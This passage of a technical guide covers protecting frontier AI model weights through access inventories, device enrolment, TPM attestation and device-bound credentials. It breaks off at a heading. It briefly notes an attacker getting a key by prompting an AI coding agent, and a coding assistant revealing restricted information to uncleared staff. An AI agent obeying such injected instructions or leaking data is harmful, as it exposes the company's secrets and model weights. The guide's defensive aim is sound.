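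The draft leaves three large questions open:

- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help;
- whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model;
- whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker.

If long-distance links prove unsafe, companies might have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

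Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but say that being thanked does not imply endorsement of the whole document. Their involvement does not commit either company to adopting it.

### Developers' promises and outside checks

A developer's public statement about security may promise something about future models or describe its current controls. Either is weaker evidence than the result of an outside test. The statements below date from 2025, and developers often revise these policies, so later versions may be stricter or looser.

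In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced more than 100 security controls as it released Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing network traffic. The company aimed these controls mainly at attackers without state backing and left sophisticated insiders out of scope, so its security target was narrower than SL3.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels. Its 2025 versions recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. However, the company presented these as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on what other developers did.

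OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required security controls for models that reached its "High" capability threshold. These controls included restricted access and independent audits, but the framework did not name a RAND level.

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 is a weaker case. It claimed that the company's security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information, but gave little detail that an outsider could check. xAI's leaked API key is not known to have exposed any weights, so it does not disprove this claim, but the company was slow to revoke it.

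The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to state which attackers it intends to protect its most capable models against. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which makes the target close to OC3. The Code's measures include a registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and a review of access permissions at least every six months. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same goal.

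Outside verification is worth more if the testers were free to attack the model weights, because a general security certificate may rest on an audit of other systems. RAND's benchmark for SL3 describes a harder test, in which the company pays an elite outside team and gives it the system's design, the source code and employee credentials. The team can then find out how far an insider, or an attacker who controls an insider's laptop, would get. A developer provides better evidence if it publishes who ran such a test, what they were free to try and whether they reached the weights than if it only names a security level.

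### Listing every route

Whatever its security target, the company needs to know what access it has already granted. The security team can start with each asset it wants to protect and list everyone and everything with access to it. A list of staff is a poor starting point because it omits programs, vendors and machines.

1. List every copy of the weights, including checkpoints and backups, along with the systems that control training jobs and the keys that protect either.
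2. For each item, find everyone and everything that can read or change it, administer the machine it is on, change the software that machine runs, or grant access to others.
3. Repeat the search for each machine and account found this way. This brings in machines that reach the weights only through others, such as a laptop that connects through a gateway.
4. Record the details of each route, as in the table below.
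5. Compare the record with the logs of the storage, login and key management systems. An identity that appears in the logs but not in the record means that the search missed something.

The invented entries below show what a record might contain. "Reach" means everything the holder could get to, including through other machines.

| Holder | Device | Credential and lifetime | Last use | How to revoke it | Reach |
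|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Work laptop | Session cookie, 14 days | Today | End the session at the login service | Checkpoints of one project |
| Backup program | Backup server | API key, no expiry | Last night | Replace the key by hand | Every checkpoint |
| Inference provider | Provider's servers | Storage key, one year | Yesterday | Disable the key and ask the provider to delete its copies | One finished model |
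| AI coding agent | Rented cloud server | Engineer's token, 90 days | An hour ago | Cancel the token, which also locks out the engineer | All code the engineer can change, including training code |
| Former contractor | Unknown | SSH key, no expiry | 14 months ago | Delete the key from each server | Login gateway and, through it, the training nodes |

The researcher's access is the most visible, but the backup program can read far more, and its key never expires. A service account like this needs a named employee responsible for it, or nobody will notice when it is no longer needed. Restoring a server from an old backup can also undo a revocation, because it may bring back an SSH key that the company has since deleted.

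The contractor's key is the easiest to deal with because removing it probably won't interrupt anyone's work. The inference provider is harder because disabling its key stops further downloads but leaves it with the copy it already has. The company also may not know which of the provider's employees can access that copy. If the company is aiming for SL3, it has to end this arrangement or exclude the model from the target.

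The agent uses the engineer's own token, so the company cannot tell from the logs which of them made a request. Giving the agent a separate identity with fewer permissions would fix this and let the company revoke its access without affecting the engineer's. The inventory should also record who can give the agent instructions, because the attacker in the METR case obtained a key by prompting an agent. Information can also leak without an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted information to employees who are not cleared to see it.

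"How to revoke it" should include how long revocation takes, preferably measured in a drill. A session that the login service can end in a minute is less dangerous than a key that somebody has to delete from 3,000 servers, even if both give the same access.

### Why the number of machines matters

Suppose the inventory shows that 40 laptops have direct access to the weights, and that each has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. If each of *n* machines has a chance *p* of compromise, the chance of at least one compromise is

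1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each laptop independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of 40 is compromised is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If the company moves direct access to five dedicated workstations with the same individual risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Over three years, the chances are about 70% for the laptops and 14% for the workstations.

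The real benefit could be larger, because a workstation used only for this purpose does not need email or general web browsing, two common ways for malware to get in. But the benefit could disappear if staff can log in to the workstations remotely from their 40 laptops, because an attacker on any one of the laptops may be able to use that connection to reach the weights.

The calculation also assumes that compromises are independent, which is unrealistic if the machines run the same software. Within hours, a malicious release like TanStack's could reach every machine that installs it.

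Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that an attacker compromises software used by all the machines and so gains access to every machine at once. The chance of at least one compromise becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^40, or about 34%, for the laptops, and about 7% for the workstations. Cutting the number of machines still helps a great deal, but it doesn't reduce the shared 2%. Even a single workstation would have a risk of about 3%, most of it from the shared software.

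Shared software weakens safeguards more when they depend on two machines. If two employees must approve each copy of the weights, an attacker may need to control both of their computers. If each computer has an independent 1% risk of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is 0.01%. Adding the shared risk raises that chance to slightly over 2%, about 200 times as high. The inventory should therefore record which software machines share, at least where their users approve each other's actions. Running different software on the two machines, or delaying updates on one of them, would reduce the shared risk, although a delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

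### What inventories miss

A company's device list usually begins with equipment the company bought, so it may omit a server that a researcher rented with a personal account, as in the METR case, or a home computer that an employee uses for work. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. A company can find some of these machines by checking expense claims for cloud services, and others by checking login records for connections from devices it has never enrolled.

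Keys are harder to find than machines because making one takes seconds and may leave no central record. RAND cites an incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Wiz, the security company that found the data in 2023, traced the exposure to a link the researchers had published for sharing AI models. The link contained a token, valid until 2051, that opened the whole storage account. Microsoft's cloud service kept no central list of such tokens, so an administrator who checked the account's settings would not have seen it. A team can search code and documents for stray credentials, as outsiders already do. One developer whom RAND cites scanned every package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and found 57 working keys for Amazon's cloud.

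Indirect routes to the weights are the easiest to overlook, because the people and programs involved may have no permission to read the weights. For example, a build system turns source code into the programs that servers run, so an engineer who can change code for the training nodes could add a few lines that copy a checkpoint. The nodes would run those lines with their own access. RAND therefore treats changes to code that can reach the weights as seriously as access to the weights themselves. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and the company must ensure that no one can bypass this rule, for instance with a "force submit" option.

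The inventory also needs to include the build system, its credentials and what it can access. A list of TanStack's maintainers and their credentials, for example, would not have included the publishing token that the attackers obtained, because the token did not exist until the build system requested it.

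## Enrolling people's devices and servers

Enrolment adds a machine to the inventory of those that have access. The company accepts a device or server as trusted and gives it an identity, usually by storing its public key or issuing it a certificate. Later checks compare the machine with that record. If an attacker enrols their own laptop under a researcher's name, the login system will accept its certificate every time. Stronger cryptography won't help, because it only confirms more reliably that the laptop is the one that was enrolled.

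Trust on first use leaves enrolment to whoever makes the connection, and Gutmann's research showed that users don't check the key. Ylonen considers reliable checking too cumbersome even for experts. Many SSH programs can refuse any key they do not recognise, but a routine reinstallation of the server may then lock people out. According to agwa.name, a more basic fault is that the warnings go to users, who cannot tell an attack from a legitimate change. On the web, public logs of new certificates can alert the server's operator, who knows whether anyone asked for one.

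### The resurrecting duckling

Stajano and Anderson, in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), proposed rules for bonding a device to an owner and later breaking the bond. They had small wireless devices in mind, such as hospital thermometers, which often cannot contact a central server. A new device has to accept commands only from its buyer, but the buyer must also be able to transfer it to a new owner.

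The name comes from ducklings, which follow the first moving, sound-making object they see after hatching. Similarly, the device accepts as its owner whoever first sends it a secret key, and it obeys only that owner until its "death". Death erases the key and returns the device to its factory state, ready for another owner. The designer chooses what causes it:

- The end of a task. A thermometer can forget its key and its patient when a nurse returns it to the bowl of disinfectant.
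- A time limit.
- An order from the current owner. This suits devices that people steal, because a thief cannot reset them, but the hardware must then resist tampering.
- An order from a third party, such as the manufacturer, who holds a master password in case the owner loses the key.

The device still accepts the first secret it receives, so a stranger nearby could send one before the buyer does. Stajano and Anderson therefore recommended that the owner transfer the secret by touching the device with an electrical contact, which leaves no doubt about which two devices are involved. They considered having people compare a digest of the key on two screens, much as SSH users are supposed to, but rejected this as tedious and error-prone.

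A company can apply these rules to a laptop by enrolling it over a cable in the office and erasing its keys before giving it to another employee. The master password is the riskiest part of the scheme, since anyone who gets it can take over every device that accepts it. An administrator account that can reset and re-enrol any laptop carries the same risk.

Enrolling thousands of servers through physical contact is slow, and a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider can't be enrolled that way at all. In both cases, the company has to rely on someone else to vouch for the machine.

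### SSH certificates

A company can remove SSH's first-contact prompt by running its own certificate authority. The authority signs each server's host key together with the server's name, and every laptop stores the authority's public key. When a researcher connects to a training node, her laptop checks the signature and the name instead of prompting her. A reinstalled node gets a new certificate, so its new host key doesn't trigger a false alarm.

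The alternative is to copy every host key to every laptop. Ylonen found that this works reasonably well for a few thousand servers. Beyond that, the lists become slow to search, and laptops that are often offline miss updates.

The authority can also sign users' public keys, and the node then admits anyone with a valid certificate for the account. These certificates expire, unlike ordinary SSH keys. Ylonen objected in 2019 that administrators could no longer look at a server and see which keys it accepts, so an audit depends on the authority's records. He also knew of no hardened authority for OpenSSH's certificate format, and said administrators had to cancel a certificate separately on every server.

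The tools may have improved since, but an attacker who takes over the certificate authority can still enrol anything. Ylonen cites public web authorities that attackers compromised or that otherwise issued unauthorised certificates, sometimes tens of thousands of certificates. Host certificates are probably worth this risk in a large company, because otherwise security depends on users checking fingerprints. Whether user certificates are worth it is less clear, and depends on how well the company protects the signing key and records what it signs.

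When a new server requests a certificate, the certificate authority has to establish that the request comes from that server, a problem that certificates don't solve.

### Enrolling a server with SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open specification for giving identities to programs and the machines they run on, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE server issues the identities, and a small program called an agent runs on each node. Based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a training node would enrol as follows.

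1. An operator registers the programs that should receive identities and the conditions for each, such as the user account it runs under.
2. The agent starts on the new node and collects proof of the node's identity.
3. The agent sends this proof to the SPIRE server, whose own identity it checks using a certificate it already holds.
4. The server verifies the proof, if necessary by asking the cloud provider, and issues the agent a certificate.
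5. The agent obtains certificates for the programs registered for that node.
6. When a program requests its identity, the agent asks the operating system which program is calling and hands over the matching certificate.

SPIFFE calls steps 2 to 4 node attestation. Here the term means establishing which machine is connecting, but not necessarily what software it runs.

An attacker who enrols a false node can obtain every program identity registered for it. An attacker with administrator rights on a genuine node can do the same, because step 6 relies on that node's operating system. Operators can limit the loss by registering few programs for each node. For instance, an inference server doesn't need the identity of the program that backs up checkpoints.

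The agent needs the certificate in step 3 to recognise the server. An agent that accepted any server at first contact would also be relying on trust on first use, this time to trust the server. An add-on by Kevin Fox uses a security chip on the server to sign the certificates that new nodes need for this check.

### Join tokens and cloud documents

The simplest proof is a join token, a single-use secret that the SPIRE server generates and an operator passes to the new agent. Join tokens work on any machine, and the operator can decide whether to enrol each one. But a join token is a bearer token, so a thief who uses it first can enrol a different machine. An automated system that creates thousands of nodes also has to deliver the tokens securely.

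Cloud providers can avoid this delivery problem by giving each virtual machine a signed document that identifies it. In Amazon's cloud, the SPIRE agent presents an instance identity document, and Google supplies an equivalent token. According to HashiCorp's *AWS Auth Method*, the company's secret-storage software, Vault, checks the signature and whether the instance is still running. On Microsoft's cloud, according to SPIRL's *Azure IMDS*, the server first sends a random number for the signed document to include, so an attacker cannot reuse an old document.

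An attacker can rent a machine from the same provider as the company, so a valid signature does not show that a machine belongs to the company. SPIRE's component for Google's cloud therefore requires a list of permitted projects. The security advisory *GHSA-q7gm-mjrg-44h9* describes a flaw in how SPIRE's Amazon component handled names that operators built from a machine's editable labels. An attacker who controlled a label before enrolment might have obtained another machine's identity. Version 0.12.1 and updates to older versions fixed the flaw.

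The larger weakness is that, by default, any program on a Google virtual machine can request the machine's identity token. Malicious code could therefore present the token to the SPIRE server and obtain the node's identities. SPIRE's *Server plugin* explains that the Google component tries to reduce this risk with trust on first use, meaning that each node may enrol once and the server rejects later attempts. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes the same rule for Amazon's identity documents, with an added check that nobody has detached the machine's main disk.

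The rule works well if the genuine agent enrols first. Malicious code that arrives later can still request a token, but the server will reject that token. If the malicious code enrols first, it receives the node's identity and the genuine agent fails to start. Both the agent and the server log the failure, and SPIRE advises operators to investigate it as a possible security incident.

According to SPIRE, this is easy to detect, but somebody has to act on the log. In a large cluster, an agent that fails to start may look like one more broken node. An automatic repair system might replace the node with another built from the same infected disk image, and the malicious code could again claim the node's identity before the agent does. Until an operator cancels the stolen identity, its holder can keep requesting certificates for the node's programs.

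According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, an agent that keeps its private key only in memory must enrol again after every restart, which a one-time enrolment rule forbids. The operator can avoid re-enrolment by storing the key on disk, but an intruder may copy it from there. Otherwise, someone has to clear the node's record before each restart, which gives malicious code another chance to enrol first.

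Enrolment can also last much longer than the certificates it produces. SPIRE's certificates expire after an hour by default, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. But SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* explains that an agent enrolled with a join token gets automatic renewals for as long as it stays connected to the server. A false node that enrols with a one-time token could therefore keep its access for months.

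### Enrolment with a security chip

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or firmware component that stores keys and signs records of what a computer booted. It can prove that a key is inside a particular chip and cannot leave it, so an attacker cannot steal the device's identity just by copying its disk. Google's *Credential Activation* and a guide by Chiang explain how a company can obtain this proof.

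The TPM derives an endorsement key from its secret seed. The same seed always gives the same key, even after someone wipes the disk, so the key identifies the chip. Many manufacturers sign a certificate for this key. For privacy reasons, the endorsement key can only decrypt, so the TPM needs a second key, the attestation key, to sign statements. The company must verify that both keys are in the same chip.

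1. The laptop sends the company's server its public endorsement key and the manufacturer's certificate. The server checks the manufacturer's signature.
2. The TPM creates an attestation key. The laptop sends the public half and a list of the key's properties, for example that the TPM generated it and will not export it.
3. The server rejects the key if its properties are unsuitable. Otherwise it computes the key's name, which is a digest of the public key and its properties.
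4. The server picks a random secret and encrypts it for the endorsement key, tying the encrypted message to the attestation key's name.
5. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it holds the endorsement key and an attestation key with exactly that name. The laptop returns the secret to the server.
6. If the secret is correct, the server knows that both keys are in the same TPM, and it can start to trust the attestation key.

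Malware might create a key in ordinary memory and present it as the attestation key. The server ties its challenge to that key's name, and the TPM will not decrypt the secret in the challenge because it does not contain the key. Misreporting the key's properties also fails, because any change to them changes the key's name.

Once the server trusts the attestation key, further keys are easier to enrol. The TPM creates a key for everyday use, such as logging in, and signs a statement about it with the attestation key. The server checks the signature and the new key's properties, then issues a certificate.

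This procedure proves which chip is present, but an attacker can buy a laptop with a genuine TPM, so the company needs a record of which chips it owns. An add-on for SPIRE, *spire tpm plugin*, accepts either a manufacturer's certificate or a digest of the endorsement key from a list the company has prepared. The list admits only the chips the company has chosen, and it also works for TPMs that have no manufacturer's certificate. But if the company compiles the list by connecting to new machines over the network and copying the keys they report, it again relies on trust on first use. It should get the digests from the supplier or read them before the machines join the network.

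The industry standard IEEE 802.1AR defines an initial device identity, which the manufacturer creates and which should last for the product's lifetime, according to Keylime's *IDevID and IAK*. An owner can add a local identity and cancel it when the machine changes owner. SPIRE can enrol nodes with device certificates that follow this standard, and SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity* describes a component that accepts only those for local identities. Like Stajano and Anderson's thermometer, which could erase the record of its patient but keep its calibration data, a server being sold should lose the company's keys but keep the record of its manufacturer.

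TPM enrolment is a good choice for laptops and for servers in a company's own data centre. On a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider's software usually supplies the TPM, so the company still has to trust the provider. Enrolment also doesn't show that a machine is free of malware, which could use the chip's keys without copying them. A company needs boot measurements, which are signed records of the software that ran at startup, to learn more about the machine's condition.

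### Additional devices for staff

For a staff laptop, the company can record the serial number at purchase and check it when the laptop requests a certificate. Keyfactor's *ACME device-attest-01 challenge PoC* describes a partial implementation of this idea for Apple devices and TPMs. The device sends a statement signed by its manufacturer, which the certificate authority can use to verify the device's permanent identifier or confirm that a security chip protects its key. The company must separately confirm who has the laptop, for instance by handing it over in person.

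An employee's second or third device needs closer scrutiny because it gets the access the employee already has. Many consumer services let any logged-in session approve a new device. At an AI company, the same policy would let an intruder on a researcher's laptop enrol their own machine.

Ylonen describes a similar weakness in SSH, which lets users authorise keys for themselves and their colleagues without approval. He also cites an early remedy, the STAR key management system, in which users uploaded a public key and requested access to an account, and an administrator had to approve the request before the system granted it. For a device that can reach weights, a second person should approve the enrolment after confirming it with the employee through a channel other than the requesting device. A touch of the employee's hardware key may be enough for a phone that can only read the company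 calendar.

The company should notify the employee about every new device and make it easy to reject one. Email alone is a poor channel, because an intruder with access to the mailbox can delete the message. A notice on the employee's other enrolled devices is harder to hide. Blocking the new device from sensitive systems for a day gives the employee time to respond.

A limit on the number of devices an employee can enrol helps only if it is tight. If the limit is one laptop and one phone, an attacker has to replace a device the employee uses, and the employee will probably notice. A limit of ten leaves unused places, so the attacker can enrol a device without replacing one.

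Enrolments should expire, perhaps after a year, or after two months without use. Renewal should repeat the original checks, because if an old session were enough, an attacker who had taken over that session could renew their access too. Employees who lose their only device need a way back in, and this route is as sensitive as a master password. If a help desk enrols a new laptop for anyone who can answer a few personal questions, an attacker who learns the answers can bypass all the other rules.

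### Accelerators that do not trust their host

The draft SL5 standard has a stricter rule for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and inference. It builds on NIST control IA-3, which requires an organisation to uniquely identify and authenticate the devices it selects before they connect. NIST does not specify how strong the method must be, and it mentions network addresses, which an attacker can fake, as one means of identification.

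Thiergart and colleagues apply IA-3 to all accelerators in weight enclaves, which are isolated network segments that hold every system with direct access to protected weights. These accelerators must authenticate with cryptographic keys rooted in their own hardware. In distributed work, they must also authenticate each other before exchanging data, "without host-mediated trust".

A compromised host could introduce a false accelerator to a training job. If the genuine chips relied on the host to tell them which others belonged to the job, they might send model data to the attacker's device. Under the draft, two accelerators could guard against this by each sending the other a random number to sign with a private key held in hardware. The host could carry the messages but could not forge the signatures.

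Each accelerator also needs a list of the identities that belong to the cluster. If the host supplied this list, it could add a false device, so an authority outside the host has to sign the list. Replacing a failed accelerator requires a new enrolment, and the company has to check the part itself before adding its identity. The draft's supply-chain measures include physical inspection and tests for counterfeits and tampering.

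IA-3 in the draft covers only accelerators in weight enclaves, so a company could meet it and still be careless about the laptops of the engineers who write the training code.

### Signs of a bad enrolment

Duplicate identities are a common sign of trouble, although many have innocent causes. Ylonen cites a study by Heninger and colleagues in which 65% of the SSH host keys found on the public internet were used by more than one host, many of them network devices such as routers. Copying a disk image after enrolment gives every new machine the same private key. In another study Ylonen cites, Balduzzi and colleagues found about a thousand images for Amazon's cloud that already contained authorised keys, which might have given a stranger access to any server built from them. They could also recover private keys from more than 200 images.

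If a key is stored in an ordinary file, a duplicate may mean that someone copied a machine's image or stole the key, and the company should replace the key in both cases. A duplicate is more alarming if the key was supposed to stay inside a TPM, because either the enrolment server never verified that the key was in the chip or an attacker has bypassed the chip's protection.

Defenders can also compare new enrolments with records outside the enrolment system. A laptop whose serial number is missing from the purchase records needs an explanation, as do a join token that no operator remembers requesting and several new nodes that appear when nobody has expanded the cluster. An agent that fails to enrol because its node has already enrolled may be recovering from a restart, which defenders can check in the restart log.

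The security team should promptly check any new device added from an old session. Suppose a researcher logged in 12 days ago and that session enrols a second laptop at three in the morning. The team should suspend the new laptop and call the researcher on a number already on file. If she did not add it, the team has to remove the laptop and end the old session, because whoever controls that session can enrol another device. The team also has to examine the machine the session came from and look for anything else the session enrolled during those 12 days.

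## Short-lived and device-bound credentials

After a login, even a carefully enrolled laptop usually holds a cookie or token that malware can copy. A company can make the copy less useful by having the credential expire soon, or by binding it to the device so that it works only with a private key that cannot leave the device. Expiry is easier to introduce because it often takes only a change of settings where the company issues its tokens. Binding requires support from both the service and the software on the device.

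### How long a stolen token works

Suppose an attacker copies a token once, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. On average, the attacker can then use the token for half that lifetime, which is six hours for a 12-hour token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute one.

As Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) point out in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, malware can wait for the user to log in to a new account and take the cookie then. This gives the attacker nearly the whole of *L*, which is more than theft at a random moment would give on average.

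Cutting a token's lifetime from 12 hours to 15 minutes reduces the average exposure by a factor of 48, but a thief may still have time to copy a model's weights. Copying a 140-gigabyte model takes almost 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, which is longer than a 15-minute token lasts. At ten gigabits per second it takes less than two minutes, and a thief who steals a 15-minute token at a random moment has that much time left in about 88% of cases. A slower download may also succeed if the storage system checks the token only at the start.

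If malware stays on the host and copies each new token, the attacker's access lasts for the time to detection plus the delay in revocation, regardless of *L*. For example, if the company takes five days to detect the malware and another two hours to revoke access, the attacker has access for five days and two hours with either kind of token.

A short lifetime does help if the company removes the malware but forgets to revoke the tokens. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* noted that stolen cookies keep working after antivirus software has removed the malware. A stolen 15-minute token expires on its own soon after the cleanup.

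Many systems cancel this benefit with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Suppose the access token lasts 15 minutes and the refresh token 90 days. A thief who copies the refresh token can use it for 45 days on average, enough to obtain more than 4,000 access tokens. The access token's short lifetime then protects only against someone who gets the access token without the refresh token, perhaps from a server's log. A company should therefore estimate its exposure from the lifetime of the longest-lived credential that can be used to obtain others.

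Short lifetimes also make every program depend on the service that issues its tokens. Ten thousand programs renewing every 15 minutes send about 11 requests a second, which an ordinary server can handle. But if the service is down for 15 minutes, they all lose access, so engineers have a good reason to ask for longer-lived tokens.

### Proof of possession

A device-bound credential relies on proof of possession, in which a device shows that it holds a private key without revealing it.

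1. When the service issues a credential, the device creates a key pair, ideally inside a TPM or a similar chip, and sends the public key. The service records this key with the session or token.
2. When the device later presents the credential, the service sends a challenge, which is a value that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the challenge with the private key, and the device returns the signature.
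4. The service checks the signature against the public key it recorded at issue. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent. If both checks pass, it grants the request or renews the credential.

A thief who copies the credential to another machine fails at step 3. Replaying an old signature doesn't help, because it answers an old challenge. The service can also compare the key with one it recorded when the company enrolled the device; without that check, the signature shows only that the same device has come back.

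### Mutual TLS, DPoP, DBSC and FIDO2

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The service can tie a token to that certificate, so the token works only on connections opened with the matching key. This method suits training clusters, where software such as SPIRE can renew the servers' certificates automatically. The client proves that it holds the key only once per connection, so the service may need to close long connections to get new proof.

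Mutual TLS is awkward in browsers, so *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023; RFC 9449) defines a method that works inside ordinary web requests by adding a signed proof to each one. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account.

When the program asks for an access token, it sends its public key and a first proof, and the issuing server ties the token to that key. For each later request, the program signs a new proof that covers the request type, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. The receiving server checks these details and compares the key with the one tied to the token, so it rejects a proof made for one address if someone presents it at another. The proof does not cover the request body, which TLS has to protect.

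DPoP also helps when the token leaks from a server. Suppose a researcher's program sends a token to an internal dashboard that an attacker controls. The attacker could try a bearer token on the checkpoint storage, but couldn't use a DPoP token there without the researcher's private key.

DPoP relies on a timestamp to show that a proof is recent, unless the server adds a challenge. Malicious code with brief access to the key can therefore sign proofs dated in the future and export them with the token. Fett and colleagues recommend the server challenge as a defence. Without it, a short token lifetime limits the damage, because each proof contains the digest of a particular token and the attacker cannot sign proofs for tokens that don't exist yet.

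Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) protect browser sessions. Rubery gives web developers an example in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. A website first issues a 30-day cookie and invites Google's Chrome browser to bind the session. Chrome creates a key pair and sends the public key to the site, which replaces the cookie with one that lasts ten minutes. When that cookie expires, Chrome pauses the user's next request and asks the site for a new one. The site sends a challenge, Chrome returns it with a signature, and the site issues another ten-minute cookie.

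DBSC is fairly easy to add because the rest of the website can keep checking cookies as before. But each cookie is still a bearer token during its ten-minute lifetime, so a single theft at a random moment gives the attacker five minutes of access on average.

FIDO2 security keys are small devices that staff plug in or tap when they log in. The key signs the website's challenge together with the website's address, so the real site rejects a signature made for a fake login page. But after login, the site usually issues an ordinary cookie. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) explains that criminals turn to stealing tokens and cookies because this kind of login makes phishing less effective. A security key alone would not have prevented the CircleCI theft, in which malware took the cookie after a two-factor login.

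| Method | Main use | When the device proves possession | Value of a copied token or cookie elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Servers and programs | At each new connection | None, if the service ties it to the certificate |
| DPoP | Programs that use OAuth | At each request | None, unless the thief also has valid proofs |
| DBSC | Browser sessions | At each cookie renewal | Works until the short-lived cookie expires |
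| FIDO2 security key | Login | At each login | Works until the session ends |

These methods cover different stages, so an AI company will probably need several. Staff could log in with FIDO2 keys and use DBSC to bind their browser sessions to their devices, while training nodes authenticate to each other with mutual TLS. Command-line tools and AI agents could use DPoP to call internal services.

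### Device-bound sessions in 2026

Of the four methods, DBSC is the newest and has the most uneven support. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced it for Chrome 145. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list a gradual rollout on Windows from that version and on macOS from version 147. Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was now on by default for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Business administrators cannot turn it off, but they can see in their audit logs when it binds a session.

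Fewer websites outside Google use Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Report URI, a website security monitoring service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. Helme (2026) reported in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device three weeks later. He believed it was one of the first live deployments outside Google. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share may differ on other sites.

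The macOS rollout also includes control groups, in which Chrome leaves the feature's key service switched off so that Google can compare results. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found that his Mac was in one. When the site offered to bind the session, Chrome abandoned the attempt without a warning. A company with Macs should therefore check on the server which sessions are bound, since the browser version alone doesn't show this.

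Support is more limited in other browsers. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (February 2026) recorded no position from the developers of Firefox or Safari. Microsoft helped design the standard, and its *Device Bound Session Credentials* lists a trial that expired in October 2025.

The design may also change. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) as a first working draft. W3C's technical reviewers would have preferred more basic functions that websites could combine themselves. They predicted that the current design would be easy for Google's partners to adopt but harder to adapt to later needs. Chrome's developers disagreed and released the design with the objection still open.

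Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in theft from the Google sessions that DBSC protects, but give no figures. Even a large reduction there would not show that total theft had fallen, because thieves can switch to unprotected sessions.

### An attacker on the live device

A hardware key cannot be copied, but an attacker who controls the host can still use it to sign. The chip that holds the key cannot distinguish the browser's requests from those of malware with the same rights.

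The specifications acknowledge this limit. W3C's draft puts it outside DBSC's goals, because signing "will likely still be available for any program running as the user". Fett and colleagues write that hostile code inside a web application "has access to utilize the signing key". They see no likely defence except keeping such code out, and leave the problem outside DPoP's scope. Mutual TLS has the same weakness. A security key that requires a touch is harder to misuse, because malware cannot touch it.

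Binding still helps defenders because, according to the W3C draft, malware "is forced to act locally and thus becomes easier to detect and mitigate". The claim about mitigation is stronger than the one about detection. With DBSC, the attacker needs the laptop at every renewal, even if the malware sends each new cookie to another machine. Once the company disconnects the laptop, the attacker cannot renew the session, and the last cookie expires within ten minutes. The exposure therefore lasts as long as it takes to detect the attack and isolate the laptop, plus at most one cookie lifetime.

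The CircleCI attacker copied the customers' secrets six days after malware infected the engineer's laptop. If the engineer's session had been bound to the laptop in this way, the attacker would still have needed working malware on it that day. Binding also makes stolen sessions harder to sell, since a buyer needs continuing access to the victim's device.

Device binding may not make detection easier, because an attacker's requests sent through the laptop lack the clues that a cookie copied to another machine can leave in the service's logs. The company therefore depends more on monitoring the laptop. Binding helps a company most if it monitors its devices closely and can disconnect one within minutes.

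### Where binding fails in practice

#### Fallback to ordinary cookies

A browser without DBSC ignores the offer to bind the session and keeps an ordinary cookie. Nearly a third of Report URI's sessions were unbound, for this or another reason. Accepting unbound sessions is reasonable for a public website meant to be open to everyone. An AI company that manages its own laptops can require a browser that supports DBSC and refuse unbound sessions on systems that provide a route to model weights.

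Even with a suitable browser, renewal can fail. Rubery's guide explains that Chrome may skip it if the website's renewal service is unreachable or if the laptop's TPM, which other programs share, has too many requests to handle. For such cases, a site may keep a second, long-lived cookie. If the site accepts that cookie for everything, binding gives no protection, because a thief can copy a 30-day cookie and use it for 15 days on average. Rubery's guide therefore requires the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations.

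The W3C draft also lets the browser report why the short-lived cookie is missing, for instance because the TPM has reached its limit. A thief's program can send the same report. The service can use these reports to diagnose faults, but it should refuse access to a checkpoint until the device has signed a challenge.

#### Malware at login

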